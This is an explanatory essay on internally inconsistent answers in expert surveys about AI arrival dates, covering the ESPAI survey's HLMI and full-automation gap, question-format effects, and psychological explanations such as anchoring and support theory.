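# Eliciting AI timeline probability distributions from experts with internally inconsistent answers

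## When are an expert's answers about AI arrival dates inconsistent?

Part of the evidence on when artificial intelligence will match or surpass human workers comes from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. Respondents estimate the probability that AI will reach some milestone by various dates, and the survey team combines the replies into a forecast for the field. The replies are often inconsistent. Some people contradict themselves within a single question, and groups that should agree on average differ by decades when the wording changes. "Inconsistency" covers several different faults, and the right treatment depends on which one is present.

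### A belief as a curve

A thoughtful respondent usually has a range of possible arrival years in mind, some more likely than others. The standard way to represent this range is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve F(t) that gives the probability that the event has happened by year t. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their report on the 2016 survey round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) treated this curve as what an ideally rational forecaster would supply.

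The curve must stay between 0 and 1, and it can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2045. It doesn't have to reach 1. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the event will never happen, their curve levels off at 70%, and they should answer "never" when asked for the year in which the probability reaches 90%. Some ESPAI respondents do write "never" or "infinity", and these are valid answers. Answers are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, which for a single event means that at least one permissible curve passes through all of them.

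A short questionnaire can't capture a whole probability curve, so ESPAI collects three points on it, in one of two formats. In a fixed-years question, the respondent gives the probability that the event happens within 10, 20 and 50 years. In a fixed-probabilities question, the respondent gives the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. These answers only loosely constrain the probabilities between the points. If a respondent says 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090, their probability for 2060 could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

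Two milestones get most of the attention. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the authors tell respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The last fixed year for HLMI is 40 instead of 50 because of a slip in an early round, which the authors kept for comparability.

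### Four ways for answers to clash

The clearest inconsistency is a cumulative probability that falls over time. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 20% within 40. If HLMI arrives within 10 years, it has also arrived within 20, so these answers imply a probability of minus 20% for arrival between year 10 and year 20. They are inconsistent whatever the respondent takes "HLMI" to mean. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call descending answers "logically impossible" in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

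The respondent may have misread the question, though. The three figures add up to 100, so they could be separate probabilities for each period: 50% for the next decade, 30% for the decade after and 20% for later. The cumulative answers would then be 50%, 80% and 100%. ESPAI allowed for this possibility. When someone had given descending probabilities to one question, it also removed that person's answers to other questions if those summed to 100. This check can miss a respondent who makes the same mistake with rising numbers, such as 20%, 30% and 50%. Unless that person gives descending probabilities elsewhere, the answers are kept as a valid forecast.

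Answers can also be inconsistent across the two formats. If someone answers the fixed-probabilities version with 5 years for 10%, 15 years for 50% and 60 years for 90%, their fixed-years answers must be between 10% and 50% for year 10 and between 50% and 90% for years 20 and 40. Suppose they answer 25%, 40% and 65%. The 25% and 65% are within those ranges, but the 40% is a contradiction, because a curve that has reached 50% by year 15 cannot be at 40% in year 20.

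Answers can pass this test and still look odd. If the person had said 51% for year 20 and 52% for year 40, a permissible curve would exist, but it would be almost flat for 25 years and then climb 38 points in the next 20. Calling those answers inconsistent requires an extra assumption about the shape of people's beliefs, for example that they follow the smooth gamma curve that ESPAI fits to each set of three answers. The clash at year 20 needs no such assumption. Grace and colleagues write in the 2016 report that the two formats pick out different points on the curve but are otherwise "logically equivalent", and that respondents do not treat them that way.

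An expert's answers are also inconsistent if one event guarantees another but the expert gives the guaranteed event a lower probability by some date. If each occupation is a task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL cannot come later than HLMI. Suppose an expert gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 and FAOL a 20% chance by the same year. That expert must assign at least a 30% chance to machines beating human workers at every task by 2050 while still being unable to do some job. Giving FAOL the higher probability would be consistent, since some tasks may belong to no occupation.

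ESPAI's aggregate results show the forbidden ordering. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues write that reaching HLMI "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close". To the extent that the two terms refer to the same event, they regard the gap as a framing effect, a difference caused by wording that should make no logical difference, and they say they do not know what accounts for it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) goes further, treating HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and expecting, in principle, the same prediction for both. Even the weaker position seems enough to make the gap a problem, because if HLMI only suggests that FAOL is close, a lag of a few years is acceptable, but sixty years is hard to describe as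 close.

The answers could still be consistent, and the preprint of the same paper has the fuller list of possible explanations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they may have taken FAOL to require that employers actually adopt the machines, despite the explicit instruction to the contrary. In either case, their answers would be consistent, but they would have answered different questions from the ones asked. Also, only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".

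That last explanation reconciles the invented respondent's two answers only if they see at least a 60% chance of serious disruption to science. Under this explanation, their 50% for HLMI by 2050 is conditional on undisrupted science. For their overall probability of HLMI to be no higher than the 20% they gave FAOL, the chance of undisrupted science must be at most 40%, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If they put the chance of disruption at exactly 60%, they must also rule out HLMI by 2050 in that case. If they put it at 80%, they can still give HLMI up to a 12.5% chance if disruption comes, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2. Someone could hold these beliefs, but they are a lot to infer from a forecast about automation.

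Some answers contradict each other however the respondent defines "occupation", as long as they use the same definition both times. Before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents in that part of the survey had forecast the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Full automation includes all four, so a person who puts the 50% date for surgeons at 2070 and the 50% date for all occupations at 2055 has contradicted themselves.

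Finally, a respondent's conditional and unconditional forecasts may conflict. Suppose a respondent gives a 60% chance that investment in AI keeps growing, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 if it does, and a 10% chance if it does not. Their unconditional probability of HLMI by 2040 must then be the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. An unconditional answer of 55% is impossible on any weighting, because it lies above both conditional probabilities. An answer of 20% is a milder case because it contradicts only the stated 60%, and would be right for someone who thought growing investment 25% likely. Both answers are strict contradictions if all four numbers refer to the same events, but researchers can detect the milder one only if they asked for the probability that investment keeps growing.

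### One person or two groups

In all these examples, one person gives both of the conflicting answers. Much of the inconsistency that people cite from ESPAI is instead between answers from different people. ESPAI randomly assigned half its respondents to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format, and kept each person on the same format throughout the survey to avoid confusion. Nobody answered the timing questions in both formats, so the gap between the two sets of answers does not show that any individual was inconsistent. The sixty-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers is also between different people. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants got the HLMI question and others got the FAOL question.

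Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so if large groups asked differently worded questions give answers that imply different probability curves, the wording must have changed some respondents' answers. The gap doesn't show whose answers changed, or how any one respondent would have answered both questions together. Someone who saw both might have noticed the inconsistency and fixed it.

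Medians make it possible to compare answers between formats. If five people's 50% dates are 8, 12, 20, 35 and 80 years away, the median is 20 years. If the same five are asked for the probability of arrival within 20 years, and their curves are still rising, two will say more than 50%, one exactly 50% and two less, so the median answer is 50%. Adamczewski relies on this property when he combines ESPAI's curves. Means lack this property. The mean 50% date of the five is 31 years, but their mean probability for year 31 could be anything from 30% to nearly 80%. If one random half of a large sample gives a median of 20 years for 50%, and the other half gives a median of 35% for year 20, the format has changed the answers.

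Averaging can also hide an individual's inconsistency. Suppose one respondent gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 40% chance within 20, while another gives 20% and 50%. The averages, 40% and 45%, rise with the time horizon as they should, even though the first respondent's answers are inconsistent.

The extinction questions in the 2023 round also show a gap between groups. One group gave the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another gave the probability that this happens through human inability to control AI, and their median was higher, even though this outcome appears to be a subset of the first. Each respondent got only one of these questions, so again no respondent contradicted themselves.

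Adamczewski mentions a more radical reading of such gaps, that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" and experts have no settled view for either wording to uncover. He calls this a rather philosophical point and combines the formats anyway because, he says, useful results require it. The point matters in practice to anyone who hopes to correct the answers, because without a settled view there is nothing to correct them towards.

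### Error, and how to measure it

If there is an underlying belief, answers can differ from it because of noise or bias. Noise is random error, which tends to average out over many answers. For example, a person who really thinks 40% may write 35% on Monday and 50% on Thursday. If such errors are typically 15 points and independent, the average of 900 answers will typically be off by about half a point (15 divided by the square root of 900). Bias is error in the same direction across answers. If most respondents read FAOL as requiring adoption, their dates will be too late, and adding another 900 respondents who read it the same way will not correct the error.

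The format gap in ESPAI is a form of bias, because the fixed-years questions produced later forecasts than the other format in 2016, 2022 and 2023. At least one format must therefore be shifting answers away from what people believe, if they hold a definite belief at all. Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether either format is more accurate.

Whether a respondent's two answers look nearly the same or wildly different can depend on the scale used to compare them. The step from 0.1% to 1% and the step from 50% to 50.9% are both 0.9 percentage points, but the first makes the event ten times as likely. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), capture this difference. With natural logarithms, 0.1% and 1% are 2.3 apart (−6.9 and −4.6), while 50% and 50.9% are only 0.04 apart. The same happens near certainty, where 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and 99.98%, about ten points higher, means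 odds of about 5,000 to 1.

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives a reason to care about incoherence before the outcome is known. Suppose one respondent says 30% within 10 years and 20% within 20, and another says 25% to both. If the event comes within 10 years, their total scores are 1.13 and 1.125. If it comes in the second decade, they are 0.73 and 0.625, and if it has not come by year 20, they are 0.13 and 0.125. The coherent pair scores better in every case, and the same is true whenever the later probability is lower than the earlier one and both are replaced with their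 average. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. Someone who says 90% and 95% is coherent, but if the event has not come by year 20, their total is 1.71, about thirteen times the incoherent respondent's score.

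## How large are the inconsistencies in surveys of AI researchers?

The largest inconsistency in ESPAI is the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation), which has appeared in all four rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest results, from answers collected in December 2024. Earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 and 2024 rounds covered authors at six venues.

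### Every task against every occupation

In each round, the survey team averages the respondents' probability curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

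The December 2024 dates are second-hand, from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The others come from the 2023 paper by Grace and colleagues, who had first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059 and moved it by a year after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

At 56 years, the gap is the smallest so far, but that doesn't mean the inconsistency is going away. Both milestones have also come closer, which would have narrowed the gap even if respondents still put the wait for FAOL at the same multiple of the wait for HLMI. That multiple rose from 2.7 in 2016 to 4.1 by December 2024.

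Some of the movement between rounds may be chance. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Between those rounds, the FAOL date moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date moved by one year. In 2023 the FAOL sample grew to 774 and the date moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested that last change among the respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would occur about 1 time in 190. Chance does not explain the gap between FAOL and HLMI well, because the gap has been more than 50 years in the same direction in four consecutive rounds.

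The size of the gap also depends on the probability level at which it is measured. In the 2023 round, the average probability reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and ten years later, in 2037, for FAOL. Adamczewski recalculated both curves from the raw data and put the 50% date for FAOL at 2110. In his version, FAOL lags HLMI by 20 years at the 20% mark, 63 years at 50% and 733 years at 80%. The 80% date for FAOL, 2843, reflects the views of people who think full automation is many centuries away or will never happen, rather than those of the typical respondent, because an average of probabilities can't reach 80% while a large minority stays near zero.

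Comparing probabilities for a single year avoids these enormous numbers. By 2047, the average probability is 50% for HLMI and below 20% for FAOL, a difference of more than 30 percentage points.

### AI research as a job and as a task

The same conflict is sharper in the 2016 round. One of the four jobs in the occupations branch was AI researcher, and Grace and colleagues broke down the answers by where respondents had taken their first degree. The median time until AI research is automated was 80 years for those who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. For HLMI, the median was 30 years in the Asian group and 74 in the North American group. So the Asian group put the automation of this one job 79 years after machines can do every task, and the North American group put it 50 years after. Respondents could perhaps defend such a gap for some occupations by arguing that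 the job is more than a bundle of tasks, but this is harder to argue about AI research because it is their own job.

Answers about the other three jobs showed no comparable inconsistency. Across the three regions, the medians were 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 10 to 20 for retail salespeople and 31 to 46 for surgeons. The North American group expected machines to match surgeons 33 years before machines could do every task, which is a coherent order. The occupations branch therefore produced late dates only for AI research and full automation, where the regional medians ran from 104 to 169 years.

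A question from the 2023 round provides similar evidence. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Computing and mathematical jobs were named most often, with 91 mentions, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and 49 for managers.

When the same survey described AI research as a task, the forecasts were in a consistent order. Respondents gave a 50% date of 19 years, about five years before HLMI, for running a machine-learning study and writing a paper that a leading conference could accept. The earlier date is reasonable because writing one good paper is less than a whole job. Of the survey's 39 tasks, the only one forecast later than HLMI, at 27 years, was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. This doesn't clearly contradict the HLMI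 forecast, because human workers can't solve such problems on demand, and a machine might outdo them at everything they can do and still fail at this.

### What the random split shows about tasks and occupations

In each of these rounds, the survey software randomly assigned question blocks to respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

The gap must therefore come from what the two groups read, but the random split does not show which words made the difference. The FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, and the HLMI question came after an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Researchers would have to vary the lead-ins and the questions separately to measure the effect of each, for example by asking half of the FAOL group about full automation without mentioning any jobs first.

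According to Portfolio, the survey team is still unsure in the newest round why the difference is so large, and suggests that the definitions and how the questions are asked may partly explain it.

### Years or probabilities

The other well-documented gap in ESPAI is between respondents who give years and those who give probabilities. These are the medians of the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski published without curve fitting.

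| Milestone | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who answered in probabilities gave it only a 30% chance by then, and reached 50% at 40 years. The first group reached 10% at 5 years and the second at 10, so the second group expected to wait twice as long at both points. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves to the answers and averaging them, with 17 years for one format and 34 for the other.

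The gap is smaller for full automation of labor (FAOL). The two groups can be compared directly only at 10%, which one group puts at 40 years and the other at 50, a ratio of 1.25 instead of 2. The FAOL medians don't strictly contradict each other, because a curve could pass through all six points by reaching 10% in year 40, staying there until year 50 and then climbing. No curve can pass through all the HLMI points, because the probability at year 20 can't be both 30% and 50%.

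This may reflect the questions more than the respondents. The fixed-years questions on FAOL stop at 50 years, when the median respondent is still at 10%, so they don't cover the part of the curve where most of the probability lies. Assuming a shape for the curve can also produce a bigger gap. If the probability rises in a straight line from 10% in year 40 to 50% in year 70, it is 23% in year 50, which is 13 points above the other group's answer. The gap for HLMI at year 20 is 20 points.

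The difference between tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers, so it is not a product of curve fitting. Among people who gave years, the median 50% date is 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median for year 20 is 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two questions is 3.0 (2% versus 30%), while the gap between the two formats for HLMI is 0.85 (30% versus 50%). At that date, changing "task" to "occupation", along with the other differences between the questions, moves the answer more than three times as far as changing the format.

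Respondents' answers to identical questions differed by more than the gap between formats. Among those who gave years for HLMI, the 15th percentile of answers for the 50% date was 7 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years, a sevenfold difference. The twofold gap between formats is smaller, but averaging doesn't remove it because the format shifts the whole group's answers.

The format gap varies by milestone. In Adamczewski's example, the job of retail salesperson, half of those who gave probabilities put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50% or less, but only about 15% of those who gave years put the 50% date later than 2043. A typical answer from the first group would therefore be among the most cautious in the second. The split is less extreme for HLMI, where one group reaches 50% at 40 years, which is still within the other group's 85th percentile.

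The format gap can be attributed to wording more clearly than the gap between tasks and occupations can, because the two versions of the HLMI question share a definition and an assumption about science. They differ little except in what the respondent has to supply.

### The format gap in 2016 and 2019

In the 2016 data, the format effect was smaller. Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date for HLMI, so the effects are proportional. Asking people to name years shortened the wait by about 29%. The sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from 1% to 49%, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the later ones or with almost none. Place of study made a much larger difference. Respondents who had studied in North America gave waits nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia, although place of study can't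 be randomised.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey from late 2019 that used the same two formats. The combined forecast of 289 NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Respondents who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than respondents who gave probabilities, so a 40-year timeline in the probability format would correspond to about 17 years in the other. The format was the only significant predictor in a regression that also included demographic characteristics and other features of the survey. Zhang and colleagues write that the format caused the shorter timelines. That claim depends on respondents having been randomly assigned to formats, though the demographic controls offer some protection if the groups differed.

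The 57% reduction is close to the 50% reduction in 2023 (17 years against 34). The 2016 and 2019 figures come from regressions on individual forecasts, while the 2023 figure compares two group averages. Still, the effect has the same direction in all three surveys over seven years, and it is a reduction of about half in the two later ones.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much lower bar than HLMI, so the forecast date should be earlier, or at least no later. Yet respondents put this easier milestone at 2060, while Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2016 answers with their own method put HLMI at 2058. The difference is not statistically significant, and opinion could have shifted in three years, but it raises the suspicion that respondents answer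 a vague question about "human-level AI" and pay little attention to the definition.

The same survey offers some evidence against this. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the old, harder definition. These respondents gave a date of 2076, 16 years later than the date new respondents gave for the easier milestone, and the harder milestone should come later. But the groups weren't randomly assigned. One consisted of new contacts and the other of people willing to take a second survey, so the 16-year gap can't be attributed to the definition.

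Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers of 49 returning respondents who were asked the question in the same format in 2016 and 2019. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a delay of 14 years in a little over three. The sample is too small to rule out chance, and changing one's mind is not incoherent, since three years of news about AI could justify a revision.

### Does the format gap appear outside ESPAI?

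The questions in *Forecasting AI Progress* and ESPAI were nearly the same. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) instead used the two formats to ask when an AI system will exist that has subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The researchers had published in 2022 at one or more of the six venues that the 2023 ESPAI used, so a different result is unlikely to come from surveying a different kind of expert.

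Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates had medians of 1% for the present, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities had medians of 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The two sets of answers disagree most at 2100, by 20 percentage points. A straight line between the second group's medians for 2030 and 2050 gives 18% in 2034, compared with the first group's 25%, so the answers for that year are compatible and, if anything, reverse the usual pattern.

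Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the 50% dates in the two formats. They found no significant difference (p = 0.88, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap at least as large), which is an exception to the ESPAI pattern. The design makes this more surprising, because respondents who gave years couldn't answer "never". Someone who saw only a 40% chance that AI would ever have subjective experience still had to name a year for 50%. Dreksler and colleagues note that this may have made the forecasts in that format too early, which should have widened the usual gap.

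The missing option probably explains some of the disagreement about 2100. The researchers' median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 10%, and the mean was 29%. Anyone who gave more than 10% could not truthfully name a year by which the probability would reach 90%. The public was more sceptical, with a median of 25% and a mean of 37%, and its answers were less consistent. Members of the public who gave years put the probability at 90% by 2075, while those who gave probabilities put it at only 60% by 2100. This fits the explanation, since more of the public needed the missing option, but two groups are limited evidence.

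Each respondent in this survey got one of the two formats. The comparison tests the effect of the format more cleanly than the effect of the subject, because several things changed at once when the question moved from automation to subjective experience. The fixed dates were calendar years, one of them 76 years away, and a respondent can think about machine feelings without imagining a list of jobs. The format gap disappeared here, so it doesn't seem to be a universal feature of how AI researchers answer questions about dates, but the reason it disappeared is unclear.

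### Wording effects on other questions

ESPAI's extinction questions, which have no date to estimate, show a smaller inconsistency. In 2023 the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (1,321 answers), while the version limited to human inability to control AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4% (661 answers). The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. In 2022 the gap was larger (4.8 points), but with only about 150 people in each group it was less than two standard errors.

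How much this matters depends on how the numbers are used. AI Impacts stresses in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that all the question variants gave similar answers, with a median of at least 5% for each. The difference between 5% and 10% hardly matters for the claim that researchers take the risk seriously, but it doubles the result of a calculation that multiplies by the probability.

Some changes in wording have no visible effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. They found no significant difference between the answers to the two versions (1,329 in total) and combined them.

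## Why do experts give inconsistent answers, and can better questions prevent it?

Psychologists have studied inconsistent probability judgements since the 1970s, mostly with students and often on questions with known answers, such as the distance between two cities. They have proposed several explanations, each with different implications for AI timelines, and the ESPAI answers fit some better than others.

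### Anchoring on the numbers in the question

People who start an estimate from some number tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Northcraft and Neale (1987) found the same effect in professionals. Estate agents who had toured a house valued it more highly when the information pack showed a higher asking price.

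The 1974 article also describes an experiment that closely resembles ESPAI's split between years and probabilities. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, some participants named a low value that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, and a high value that they thought had a 90% chance of being too high. Other participants saw the medians of those values and gave the odds themselves. If the format made no difference, they would typically have given odds of 9 to 1 (10% and 90%), but they gave 3 to 1 (25% and 75%). Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people who name a value start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it, while people who name a probability start from even odds or from the value in front of them.

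The ESPAI answers fit only half of this pattern. In 2023, respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50. By analogy, respondents asked for probabilities should have given about 25% for year 5 and 75% for year 50. As expected, they were more cautious about the later years, giving 50% for year 40. But they gave only 10% for year 10, so they could hardly have given 25% for year 5. The probability format in ESPAI therefore made early arrival look less likely, whereas a pull towards even odds would make it look more likely.

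A different anchor, the respondent's first answer, might explain this. Someone who starts with a low probability for year 10 may not raise it enough for years 20 and 40. If so, asking about year 40 first should produce earlier forecasts from similar respondents. A survey could check this by reversing the order for a random half of its sample.

### Spelling out the parts of an event

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description's support, s, is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Spelling out the parts of an event, which they call unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind and so raises the description's support.

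Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford undergraduates for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

Experts, too, can give probabilities that add up to more than 100% when each outcome is judged separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a heart-attack patient to physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each physician for the probability of one outcome. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. No single physician was incoherent, because each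 gave only one number. The question is similar to one about AI timelines, since it asks when an event will occur.

For AI, the theory predicts that listing routes to HLMI would make forecasts earlier and that listing obstacles would make them later. The FAOL (every occupation) question seems to make forecasts later because it follows questions about particular jobs, and every job that seems hard to automate is a reason to answer "not yet".

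Unpacking may well contribute to the gap between tasks and occupations, but an effect of the size seen in physicians would account for only a small part of it. The median probability for year 20 was 30% for HLMI, which corresponds to a support of 3 for "yes" and 7 for "not yet". If thinking about jobs doubled the support for "not yet" to 14, the probability would fall to 3/17, or 18%. To reach the 2% that respondents gave for FAOL, the support for "not yet" would have to rise to 147, 21 times its starting value. In another of the medical experiments, physicians gave 50% to all the diagnoses missing from a short list, and 69% in total to the same diagnoses when a longer list named some of them, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. Unpacking also can't explain the gap between years and probabilities, since both groups read the same description of HLMI.

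### How the question divides the future

Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people asked to spread probability over a set of options tend towards giving each option an equal share. Their answers therefore depend on how many options there are and where the boundaries lie. This tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. AI researchers know their subject, but few are professional forecasters.

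The fixed-years question on HLMI divides the future into four periods: the next 10 years, years 10 to 20, years 20 to 40, and later or never. Suppose a respondent believes the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but their answers average these beliefs, with 70% weight, and an equal split across the periods, with 30% weight. The first period becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 14.5%, and the cumulative answers for years 10, 20 and 40 become 14.5%, 36% and 64.5% instead of 10%, 30% and 60%. If the survey also asked about years 5 and 15, there would be six periods, four of them before year 20. The same respondent, with the same beliefs, would then give 41% for year 20 instead of 36%.

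ESPAI asks for cumulative probabilities, so respondents may never think in terms of periods. The answers also limit how strong the lean toward an equal split can be. An equal split would put FAOL at 50% by year 20, so even someone who thought it impossible by then would answer 15% if they gave the equal split a weight of 30%. The median answer was 2%, which allows a weight of at most 4%. For HLMI, an equal split would give 25% by year 10, so the 10% answer allows a weight of up to 40%. The lean may therefore affect HLMI forecasts, but it has little effect on the typical FAOL answer.

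### Random error that produces a lean

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggest that people reason according to probability theory but make random mistakes. In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by recalling cases and counting those in which the event occurred. The person has a probability d, below one half, of misreading each case and counting a "no" as a "yes" or the reverse.

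If the true share of cases is p, the person counts a case as a "yes" in two situations. Either it is a "yes" and they read it correctly, with probability p(1−d), or it is a "no" and they misread it, with probability (1−p)d. Adding these gives the expected answer:

(1−2d)p + d

If someone's underlying belief is 2% and d = 0.1, then 20 out of 1,000 cases are a "yes", and the person counts 18 of them. The other 980 are a "no", and the person wrongly counts 98 of those as "yes". The total is 116, so the expected answer is 11.6%. Each case is equally likely to be miscounted, but there are far more "no" cases to miscount. For a belief of 90%, the imbalance is reversed, and the expected answer is 82%.

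| Underlying belief | Expected answer, d = 0.05 | Expected answer, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 30% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% |

Random error in a person's thinking can thus produce bias in their answers, and a larger sample won't remove it.

For timelines, the model predicts that people overstate the chance of very early arrival and understate how sure they are of eventual arrival. It predicts no distortion at 50%, where people's answers match their beliefs on average, so it can't easily explain why two wordings give different 50% dates. And if people who are asked for a year repeat the same mental count for different years until it comes out at 50%, both question formats should produce the same distorted curve.

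The model explains some of the results that motivated support theory. Each separate judgement adds its own d, so splitting an event into n parts raises the total by (n−1)d on average. For the students' three natural causes, an excess of 15 points implies d = 0.075. The physicians' four outcomes should add up to 1 + 2d, so a total of 164% implies d = 0.32. Physicians are unlikely to misread almost a third of the cases they recall, which suggests that the descriptions themselves also had an effect.

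Costello and Watts also tested a combination of judgements in which the errors should cancel. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero for any two events. In their model, d is added twice and subtracted twice, so the average should still be zero. They asked students about everyday weather events and found averages close to zero, although the same students showed the usual biases in their separate answers. It is less certain that the model applies to AI forecasts. People can count the rainy days they remember, but HLMI has not arrived, so a researcher forecasting it would have to count imagined futures.

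The Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) is a rival model that produces the same line. It assumes that a person reads every case correctly but pulls their answer towards 50% because they know a handful of cases is weak evidence. If they draw N cases and count S of them as a "yes", they answer (S + β) / (N + 2β), where β sets the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, the expected answer is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as in the other model with d = 0.1.

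The two accounts predict different effects from further thought. In the Bayesian sampler, someone who considers 98 cases instead of 8 gives an expected answer of 3% for a belief of 2%. In Costello and Watts's model, considering more cases makes the answer steadier but leaves the average at 11.6%. The Bayesian sampler with eight cases also can't produce an answer below 10%, whereas under Costello and Watts's model, a person who believes 0% and imagines six futures has a 53% chance of reading all six correctly (0.9 to the sixth power) and answering 0%. At least half of the ESPAI respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL within 10 years answered 0%. Their answers aren't strong evidence for either account, since they may simply have reasoned that full automation in 10 years is out of the question.

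### Different readings and little prior thought

Two groups given different wordings of a question may both answer sensibly, but about different things. If so, a clearer definition should narrow the gap between their answers, while more thought about the original wording might not. This may be true of the question about when machines could do the job of AI researcher. AI Impacts reports that it was the most-skipped ordinary question in 2023, with 10% of those who saw it leaving it blank, compared with an average of 4%. People who do the job may find it harder to say what it consists of.

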